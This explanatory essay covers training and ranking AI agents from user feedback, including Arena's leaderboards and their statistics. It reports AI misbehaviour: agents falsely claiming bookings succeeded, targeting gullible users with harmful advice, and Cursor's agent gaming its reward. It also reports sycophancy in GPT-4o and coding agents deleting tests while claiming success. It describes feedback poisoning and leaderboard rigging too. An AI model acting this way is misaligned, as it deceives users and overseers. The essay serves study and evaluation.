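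The second stage also used conversations without a purchase. A language model picked out messages in which customers criticised a recommendation, rejected it, compared products or mentioned a need the agent could have guessed. For example, a traveller might write, "I told you I can't fly on Friday." A copy of the agent reads this message and then assigns a probability to each word of a fresh answer to the traveller's earlier request. It gives the Friday flights a low probability, and training moves the original agent's probabilities towards the copy's. The agent improves on its earlier answer without anyone writing a better one. The researchers discarded cases in which the customer changed the subject or left, because these gave little evidence of the recommendation's quality.

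Even sincere praise can be a bad reward signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules. Rewarding every praised answer would have encouraged more answers like these.

Users give some reactions without trying to. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse and eye movements to judge chatbot answers. But its reward model needs those movements as input, so users have to look at new answers in every round of training.

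### Who presses the button

Suppose 1,000 people use the travel agent and 600 of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the others press a feedback button, the company receives 6 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Measured approval is 6/26, or 23%, when the true figure is 60%. More users wouldn't correct this error. A million users would give 6,000 thumbs-up and 20,000 thumbs-down, which is still 23% approval.

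If the company knew how often each group responds, it could divide each group's presses by its response rate. Six presses at a rate of 1% stand for 600 people, and 20 presses at 5% stand for 400, which gives the right answer. But to learn the rates, the company has to find out what the silent users think.

The most reliable way is to ask a random sample and follow up with those who don't reply. With 100 answers from such a sample, the estimate would usually fall within ten points of 60%, which is much better than the estimate from 26,000 volunteered presses. But if the company sends the question to everyone and counts only those who choose to answer, the original bias returns.

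Weighting responses by what the company knows about its users is less effective. It helps if frequent flyers press the button more often than other people, but not if dissatisfied people are five times as likely to press as satisfied people within every group, because the company can't see who is dissatisfied.

Biased feedback can still show whether a new version is better. In an A/B test, a developer assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results. If the new version satisfies 700 of 1,000 users and the response rates stay the same, the developer will receive 7 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, so measured approval rises from 23% to 32%. Both percentages are too low, but they correctly show an improvement. The comparison fails if the new version changes who responds. Suppose the new version satisfies no more users than the old one, but it ends its messages with "Tap the thumb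 if you're happy!" and 5% of satisfied users now press the button. Measured approval would still rise, from 23% to 60%.

The company could instead measure something it can see for every booking, such as whether the traveller kept it. But some travellers keep a bad booking because it isn't refundable.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes another correction, in which production systems record the probability of each action they take and adjust for it during learning. If the old agent offered a train on only one in ten suitable trips, the company counts each reaction to a train ten times when it estimates how well an agent that always offers trains would do. This corrects for the trains the old agent didn't offer, but not for passengers who didn't respond.

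The hardest part of learning from incomplete feedback is that real users' silence often depends on how satisfied they are. Experiments that withhold feedback at random avoid this difficulty. For example, *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) withheld a simulated user's feedback on a random half of tasks.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In the travel example, a good booking earns 0.01 points on average and a bad one loses 0.05, so training would still favour good bookings. Training goes wrong when something other than quality leads people to press a feedback button.

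In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta on a chatbot whose users can attach a heart to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, after raising the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10% to give the model enough to learn from. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and gave each at least a million real prompts.

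| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains are real but small in absolute terms. A 28% increase means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. The margin of error on the 9.7% figure runs from about 1% to 19%. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and its safety scores fell somewhat.

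The goodbyes arose because people often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as others to receive one. The version trained hardest on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. An AI travel agent with this habit might say goodbye before asking whether the traveller needed a hotel.

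The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users seldom react positively when a chatbot refuses. Filtering these cases out of the training data made little difference, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

They had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to come back. When the share of messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. But enthusiastic people may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so this doesn't show that earning hearts makes users more satisfied.

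Coding agents have found other ways to earn undeserved reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an agent that Cursor retrains on users' reactions as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the training program originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid the penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Later the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward to fix the problem.

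Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with live users, since people trying to get work done will complain. This is probably true of an agent that won't edit code, but less true of one that tells people what they want to hear.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week.

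OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). This was an early assessment, and it doesn't estimate how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

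Before the release, some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But they hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. The other tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

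The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had just used as reward. If users like flattery, a more flattering model will get better ratings and look like an improvement. An independent check has to measure something else, such as whether the model still tells users when a plan is bad.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some versions before release. It also said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results were good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That aim is sensible but difficult, since Han and colleagues warn that distant outcomes, such as whether a user returns, are much harder to predict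 from a single response.

### Targeting the users who can be manipulated

The GPT-4o update made the model more flattering in general. A model trained on user feedback could also learn to treat users differently depending on what each one rewards. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to produce more of the responses that got a thumbs-up and fewer of those that got a thumbs-down.

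In one test, which closely resembles the travel example, a user asked the agent to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the agent admitted the error. After training, the agent often claimed that the booking had gone through. In other cases it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if there had been no error.

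In another test, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs again. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only some users reward encouragement, and gave those users background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the other users appropriate advice. Differences between the two groups other than gullibility also worked as cues.

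An average over all users would hardly reveal this targeting. If the chatbot gives harmful advice to every one of the 2% and to nobody else, 98% of its advice is still fine. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy:

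- **Adding safety examples to the training data.** This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have mistaken it for a success.
- **Having another model remove harmful conversations before training.** The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking test, filtering stopped the agent from claiming false successes, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

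Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When the researchers let a trained model write private notes before answering, the notes nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The main objection is that no real people took part. A model that simulates a user may reward things that a person wouldn't, and the agent may have learned to exploit the simulator. Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic, because simulated users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and then rated the agent more highly. They tested the 2% case only in the therapy setting. But they found similar harmful behaviour with larger models from another family, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one small model.

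Another weakness of the booking test is that the tool always failed, so the agent had no honest way to please the user. Critics found a similar weakness in Wen and colleagues' reading task. If the booking tool usually worked, the agent could earn good feedback by making the booking, though it would still gain from hiding the occasional failure. Companies also seldom train on user feedback alone. Meta and OpenAI both combined it with other rewards, and Meta's version with less weight on hearts didn't show the repeated goodbyes.

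Later events support parts of the argument. The GPT-4o update showed that a widely used model can become sycophantic after training that includes user feedback, and that ordinary tests can miss the change. Cursor's agent found loopholes while learning from real users. Neither model singled out vulnerable people. But doing so requires information about the user, and agents that remember earlier conversations have more of it. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

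A developer can check for targeting by giving the agent the same request from users with different histories. Suppose the travel agent admits a failed booking to a user who often complains but not to one who always says thank you. The averages could look fine even though the polite user has no ticket and doesn't know it.

### When users corrupt the feedback

The users discussed so far have been honest. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user with no special access can use feedback to change a model's behaviour for everybody. In the experiments, such feedback made models more likely to accept invented facts, repeat false financial news and write insecure code. General test scores hardly changed, so a developer who watched only those would not have noticed.

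In these experiments, adding a large amount of honest feedback gave surprisingly little protection against one person's votes, although companies have often assumed that everyone else's votes would outweigh them. The protection was probably weak because honest votes cover thousands of unrelated subjects, so few of them contradict a false claim about one obscure topic.

Hillel and colleagues used only small open-weight models and simulated the collection of feedback. They couldn't test the private safeguards of commercial systems. The effect was strongest when a model had to choose between two given answers. In open-ended replies, the invented facts and false news mostly didn't appear unless corrupted feedback made up a very large part of the data, though the insecure code appeared more readily.

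They call for audits of user feedback and stronger defences, but didn't test any. Cobot learned separately for each user, so even User M's 594 rounds of feedback had little influence when M was out of the room. The travel company could use this defence for personal tastes, so that a traveller's votes change only their own bookings. For anything that affects everyone, it could cap the number of votes counted from each account, and have someone check factual claims and security-related changes before training on them. A cap is much less useful against a person with many accounts.

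*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates how far an attacker who adapts during training could shift a learned reward, so that a developer can know the worst case in advance. It applies this to a very simple reward model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. A guarantee for that model doesn't carry over to a large language model trained directly on users' votes. A developer who trains a model that way still has to compare its answers before and after each update, including on obscure subjects that few honest users ask about.

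## Ranking agents by the votes and sessions of many users

Live users can also help a buyer choose between agents. Suppose 12 suppliers each offer the travel company an agent. The company could have a few experts test the agents, or it could rank them by combining results from thousands of employees who use them. Public leaderboards take the second approach. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley.

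### From votes to scores

A visitor to Arena types a request and gets answers from two models whose names the site hides. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or says both are bad, and only then sees the names. Hiding the names stops people from voting for a brand. By June 2026, visitors had cast more than 10 million votes, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

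Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one. It then stretches the scores onto the scale used for chess ratings:

odds of winning = 10^(lead / 400)

An agent that leads another by 400 rating points has 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote between them. With a lead of 100 points it is expected to win 64% of votes, and with a lead of 10 points only 51.4%.

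Small leads take many votes to establish. The usual way to measure the uncertainty in the scores is the bootstrap, in which a program draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fits the scores again. The program does this several hundred times, and the middle 95% of a model's scores is its confidence interval. For two closely matched models with n direct votes between them, the margin of error on the lead is roughly 680/√n points. The margin is about 22 points with 1,000 votes and 7 points with 10,000, so a 10-point lead takes about 4,600 votes to establish. Arena publishes confidence intervals with its scores and uses them to mark which models are tied.

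The formula can also absorb some of the voters' biases. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two biases in the new votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula. With only the first, the formula becomes:

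P(left answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c))

If equally good models win 52% of the time when they appear on the left, the fitted c is about 0.08, and neither model's rating gains from its position. Arena has offered a similar correction for length and formatting since 2024. These corrections only work for biases that someone has noticed and can measure.

### What critics of Arena found

The best-known criticism is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues. Several of them worked at Cohere, a company whose models Arena ranks. They found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

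If a company tests 27 equally good versions and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, by luck alone. New votes after the release would gradually remove this advantage. If the versions actually differ, the company also learns from private testing which one Arena's voters like best, and new votes won't remove that advantage.

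Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To measure the data's effect, they trained a model with and without it. The win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions that resembles Arena's, rose from 23.5% without the data to 49.9% with it.

Arena replied that its testing policy was public and open to every company, and that it published scores only for models that companies released. It also objected that a model grades ArenaHard, so the gain there didn't show how much a company could gain with human voters.

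A case in April 2025 had already cast doubt on the reply about released models. A version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place on Arena, but the version Meta released to the public ranked around thirtieth. Arena said Meta had not followed its policy as Arena intended, and tightened the policy.

Other critics studied how easily someone could rig the ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, even though the names were hidden. In a simulation, about a thousand dishonest votes were enough to move a model up or down the ranking. Arena's staff took part in the study and added defences, including logins and tests for bots.

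Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found an attack that needs fewer votes. The site had more than 190 models, so only about 1% of comparisons included the target, the model an attacker wanted to promote. But all the scores are fitted together, so votes between two other models also affect the target's rank. In a simulation based on 1.7 million real votes, an attacker who used every comparison could raise the target's rank with a few hundred votes.

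A few votes can change the ranking even when nobody cheats. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues searched 57,477 Arena votes for those with the most influence on the ranking, and found that removing two changed which model came first. On a smaller set of comparisons made largely by experts, they had to remove about 3% to change the top model. Two votes can decide first place only when the leading models are almost tied, which the confidence intervals should already show. The finding is a good reason to ignore the order of near-ties, but it doesn't show that the whole ranking is unreliable.

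### Comparing whole jobs

A user can read two chat answers in about a minute, but to compare two agents they must wait for both to finish a job and then check the work. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that analyse data. Users supplied their own data and question, and two agents each wrote a report, which averaged 13 pages and took 12 minutes to produce. All the agents ran on the same software and differed only in the language model that controlled them. Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

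Claude Opus 5 came first with 1,858 points, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,725. This 133-point lead means users would prefer Claude Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol about 68% of the time. The confidence interval for the lead runs from 73 to 196 points, or from 60% to 76% of votes. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because the bootstrap treated every vote as independent although people cast 2.6 votes each on average. Users also chose one of the two models before the site hid the names. If they picked models they thought suited the task, the scores partly reflect those choices.

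Sun and colleagues asked voters for their reasons. Of the 1,751 votes that included a reason, 61% mentioned completeness, 49% accuracy, 32% better charts and 11% speed. Claude Opus 5 ranked first among votes that cited completeness or charts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was second overall, ranked first among votes that cited accuracy, so a company that cares mostly about accuracy might choose it.

The researchers also checked which measurable features were associated with winning, after adjusting for which models were competing. They scaled each feature so that one unit was a typical difference between two reports. A one-unit lead in the number of figures went with 1.68 times the odds of winning, enough to raise an even chance to 63%. The association was almost as strong for tables (1.58) and longer running time (1.59), while word count had no clear association of its own. These results don't show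 that adding figures to a report would win votes, since a more thorough analysis may need more figures.

The result for running time also leaves out impatient users. When one agent had finished and users stopped the other before it was done, they did so within ten minutes in 81% of cases.

Comparisons take even longer with robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) used evaluators at seven universities who had the same model of robot arm. Each evaluator chose a task, arranged the objects, ran two control programs in turn without knowing which was which, and picked the better one. Just over 600 comparisons of seven programs produced a more accurate ranking than the usual method of testing a fixed list of tasks in one laboratory. Letting evaluators choose the tasks gave more variety than one laboratory could, though robotics researchers still thought of the tasks.

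When each test takes this many resources, it helps to choose the next one carefully. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that pick a task and two agents, receive the scores, and update the ranking. Chess-style ratings reliably reduced ranking errors. A newer method, which is designed to rank the Condorcet winner first if there is one, did about as well on artificial data and clearly better on agents playing Atari games. None of these tests involved human judgements.

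### One agent per session

Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, records what happens while users do their own work with an agent, and doesn't ask them to compare anything. Each session uses one agent, and the site picks its main language model at random. In one week, users gave the agents 160,480 tasks, including writing code (17.5%), research (10.8%) and planning (10.6%), and sessions averaged about 16 tool calls, such as running a command or searching the web.

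At launch, Arena computed five signals from each session:

| Signal | What Arena measured | Source of the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | The user |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints | The user's messages |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it | The user's next messages |
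| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after its own error before one worked, with a penalty for giving up | The computer's error messages |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | The list of available tools |

(Bash is a program for typing commands to a computer.)

When the site assigns models at random, each one gets a similar mix of easy and hard jobs, so the difference in average results is an estimate of what the model itself contributes. If users chose their own models, they might give the hardest jobs to the strongest one, which would then fail more often, and a simple comparison of success rates would be misleading.

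For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with the average for a baseline, usually an equal mix of all the models. Some models may get more sessions than others, and their share may change over time, so the estimate has to weight the sessions. Let Y be the outcome of a session (1 for success, 0 for failure) and p the probability that the site would assign that session the model it got. In its standard form, the estimate is:

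model's average = (sum of Y/p over the model's sessions) / (sum of 1/p over the model's sessions)

baseline = (sum of Y/p over all sessions) / (sum of 1/p over all sessions)

effect = model's average − baseline

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions makes the estimate "self-normalised". This keeps each average between 0 and 1 and reduces the influence of a few heavily weighted sessions.

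To see why the weights matter, suppose the site has 10,000 sessions a week. A new model gets 20% of them in its first week and succeeds in 1,400 of 2,000. In the second week users bring harder jobs, and the model gets 5% of sessions and succeeds in 250 of 500. Its raw success rate is 1,650/2,500, or 66%, because most of its sessions came in the easy week. The weights are 1/0.20 = 5 for the first week and 1/0.05 = 20 for the second:

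(5 × 1,400 + 20 × 250) / (5 × 2,000 + 20 × 500) = 12,000 / 20,000 = 60%

This is the success rate we would expect if the model had handled every session in both weeks.

Suppose a model succeeds in 62% of 2,000 sessions, its assignment probability never changes, and the baseline is 55%. Its effect is 7 percentage points. The standard error of the 62% is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 2,000), or 1.1 points, so the 95% margin is about 2 points either way. The baseline adds very little uncertainty if it draws on many more sessions. Arena calculates an effect like this for each signal and averages them to get the overall score, which it calls net improvement.

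On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) had 1.8 million sessions from 49 models. Claude Opus 5 led with a net improvement of 12.19%, at $1.78 per task. GPT 5.5, at its "high" setting, scored 7.73% at $0.74 per task, which is about 63% of the improvement for about 42% of the price.

A model's score can fall without the model getting worse. Suppose four baseline models have success rates of 62%, 58%, 52% and 48%, which average 55%. If a new model with a 68% rate replaces the weakest, the average rises to 60%, and the first model's effect drops from 7 points to 2. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so that the ranking reflects current models and tasks.

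As in any A/B test, random assignment doesn't correct for a model that changes who responds, for example by asking for approval.

### When better agents got no credit

Two of the original signals had a flaw that randomisation couldn't fix, because they counted only sessions in which something had gone wrong.

Suppose agent X makes 10 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 5 of them after the user corrects it. Agent Y makes 40 mistakes and fixes 30. On the original steerability signal, Y scores 75% and X scores 50%, although Y made four times as many mistakes and left twice as many unfixed. X's mistakes may also have come on harder jobs, so the two percentages may not measure the same kind of work.

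On 30 September 2026 Arena changed the signal to cover every turn it could judge, so that getting things right the first time counts. Repeated corrections still lower the score more than a single correction that the agent acts on at once. Arena said it made the change because the newest models needed fewer corrections and the old score gave them no credit for this.

Bash recovery changed for a similar reason on 12 October and became Bash Reliability. It now measures failures per command, so an agent that never fails gets the best score. The old rules also misclassified some commands, by treating an empty search result as an error or missing an error that a later command had hidden. They counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even an unrelated one. A model grader now reads each command and decides whether it failed and why.

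Arena revised the signals again on 18 November, when it published updated definitions and introduced an Agent Arena Index. For the two earlier changes, Arena promised to recalculate old scores under the new rules. A buyer comparing scores from different months should check that they use the same definitions.

### Failures that users miss

Users see what an agent delivers, but often can't tell how it did the work or whether it did everything it claims. Arena found that agents usually completed every part of a multi-part request, but occasionally left one unfinished and presented the job as complete. If users believe the agent in such a case, they will click "approve" on unfinished work.

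Arena introduced a separate ranking for such problems, the Arena Alignment Index, in October 2026. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions, using three signals that Arena's *Product Changelog* lists as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Users supply the work, but the score depends on failures in the sessions, not on which agent they preferred. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best. Newer models generally did better than older ones, but Arena reports that even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

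Measuring how often rare failures happen takes many sessions. An equal split would give each model about 3,300 sessions. If a model fails in 2% of them, the margin of error is about half a percentage point. The index could therefore distinguish that model from one that fails in 4% of sessions, but not from one that fails in 2.3%.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, gives an idea of how rare such failures are. It covered 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. A model grader used a detailed rubric to check each session for overselling, in which the agent made its work sound more complete or certain than it was, and monitor evasion, in which it weakened checks on its work without permission. In one session, an agent deleted a test it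 couldn't convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

The grader found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%, so the rate depends heavily on who uses which agent, and for what. The models weren't assigned at random, and Zhang warns that the data can't support comparisons between them.

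Grading errors also matter more when failure rates are low. If 1% of sessions contain a severe failure, and the grader catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of the others, the measured rate will be about 2%, and about half of the flagged sessions will be false alarms. Zhang's team designed the rubric with particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases.

Users would be the wrong judges of some behaviour even if they saw all of it. Somebody who asks an agent to help with a scam, for example, will be pleased if it does. Arena's safety ranking of December 2026 therefore uses requests from users but not their judgements. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. Arena ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models in an environment cut off from the internet, and other models graded how they behaved.

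On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate ranged from 3.6% for the safest, Inkling 2 Small, to 44.2% for the least safe, MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Over five attempts, that model complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If every run had the same independent 44.2% chance of compliance, that figure would be about 95%, so the model must refuse some requests fairly consistently.

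The test also showed why a grader has to look at actions as well as words. Models complied in 26.9% of runs when they called a tool straight away, compared with 2.1% when they replied in words first. Some refused only after they had started to act. The ranking is a preview. It leaves out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and the test had no real person to rephrase a request or push back after a refusal.

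### Models in place of voters

Models already grade what users can't see, so a developer might also use them to cast the votes. Models are faster than users, even when a vote requires reading two 13-page reports.

Sun and colleagues tested this by showing three model graders 500 of the pairs that people had voted on. Each grader matched the human vote 66% to 67% of the time, not much above the 50% expected from guessing. Two people wouldn't always agree on these reports either, but the study doesn't measure how often they would.

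What matters for a ranking is whether the disagreements are random. Suppose people prefer agent X to agent Y 60% of the time, and a model grader matches each human vote with a probability of 67%, whichever way the person voted. The grader will then choose X this often:

0.60 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0.33 = 53%

X still wins, but its win rate is now only 3.4 points above 50%, down from 10. The developer therefore needs almost nine times as many comparisons to detect the lead, though model votes are cheap. If the grader instead consistently prefers a different kind of work, more votes will only make the developer more confident in a different ranking.

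In DSArena, people chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, while the graders did so 57% of the time. The graders were more likely than people to choose the agent that had made more tool calls, and they gave more weight to validation and statistical support in their explanations.

In 37 pairs, the graders agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Human voters chose the more correct report in only 15 of these pairs, while the graders chose it in 25 to 29. Part of the graders' advantage comes from having decided themselves which report was more correct. It would have been better to have an independent statistician decide this.

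The graders' rankings also differed from the human one, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of this difference is noise, since each of the 12 models appeared in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons.

Arena found that model graders choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them, a bias large enough to reverse a result. If people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time. On the chess scale, the model's rating would move from 70 points behind to 131 points ahead. A developer can reduce the problem by never using a model to judge its own answers, though the grader may still favour answers from a closely related model.

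Giving model graders better evidence helps somewhat. People who vote on a website or a game click around in it, while most model graders only read the code. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had an agent use each website, then gave the grader a record of what happened. They tested this on 6,858 pairs of websites that Arena's users had voted on. Agreement with the human votes rose from 65.6% to 69.1% with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, but didn't clearly improve with GPT 5.6 Luna.

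The approach worked better for questions of fact. When the grader judged whether a game met a stated requirement, such as a character being able to stand on a platform, its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 81.6%. Feedback from using the game also let an agent repair 75.5% of broken requirements within five attempts, compared with 55.4% when it checked only the code.

Chi and colleagues also trained a reward model on 20,160 earlier votes. It agreed with new votes 68.2% of the time when given only the code and 70.2% when also given the record of use, slightly better than the graders that hadn't trained on votes. AutoEval, which Arena launched in July 2026, works similarly. Reward models trained on millions of Arena users' votes give a new model a provisional score until people have voted on it. This method matches human taste more closely than an ordinary model grader does, but like any reward model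 it can misjudge kinds of answer that earlier voters never saw.

The same month, Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models on factual accuracy as well as preference. This is a sensible way to divide the work, because voters know which answer they find useful but seldom check every fact in it. The ranking will still depend on how many preference points someone decides to deduct for an error.

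### Who pays for the ranking

Arena is now a business, and many of its customers are companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling model developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' judgements. Constantin reports that by June 2026 this service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Arena had earlier raised $150 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in the AI developer Mistral. In October it raised another $200 million, at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

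A ranking that customers pay for indirectly could favour them even if nobody alters a vote. Arena decides which models to show more often, how many private tests to allow, and which signals count. Arena had good reasons for its changes to steerability and Bash Reliability, but they also moved many models up or down.

When Arena announced in 2025 that it would become a company, it promised that its leaderboard would never favour or disadvantage any provider. It has since published its ranking software and the history of its leaderboards, and it publicly explains changes to its methods. Outsiders can use the software to check how a given set of votes turns into scores. To check for favouritism, they would also need to know how often Arena showed each model and which private tests it ran for each provider.
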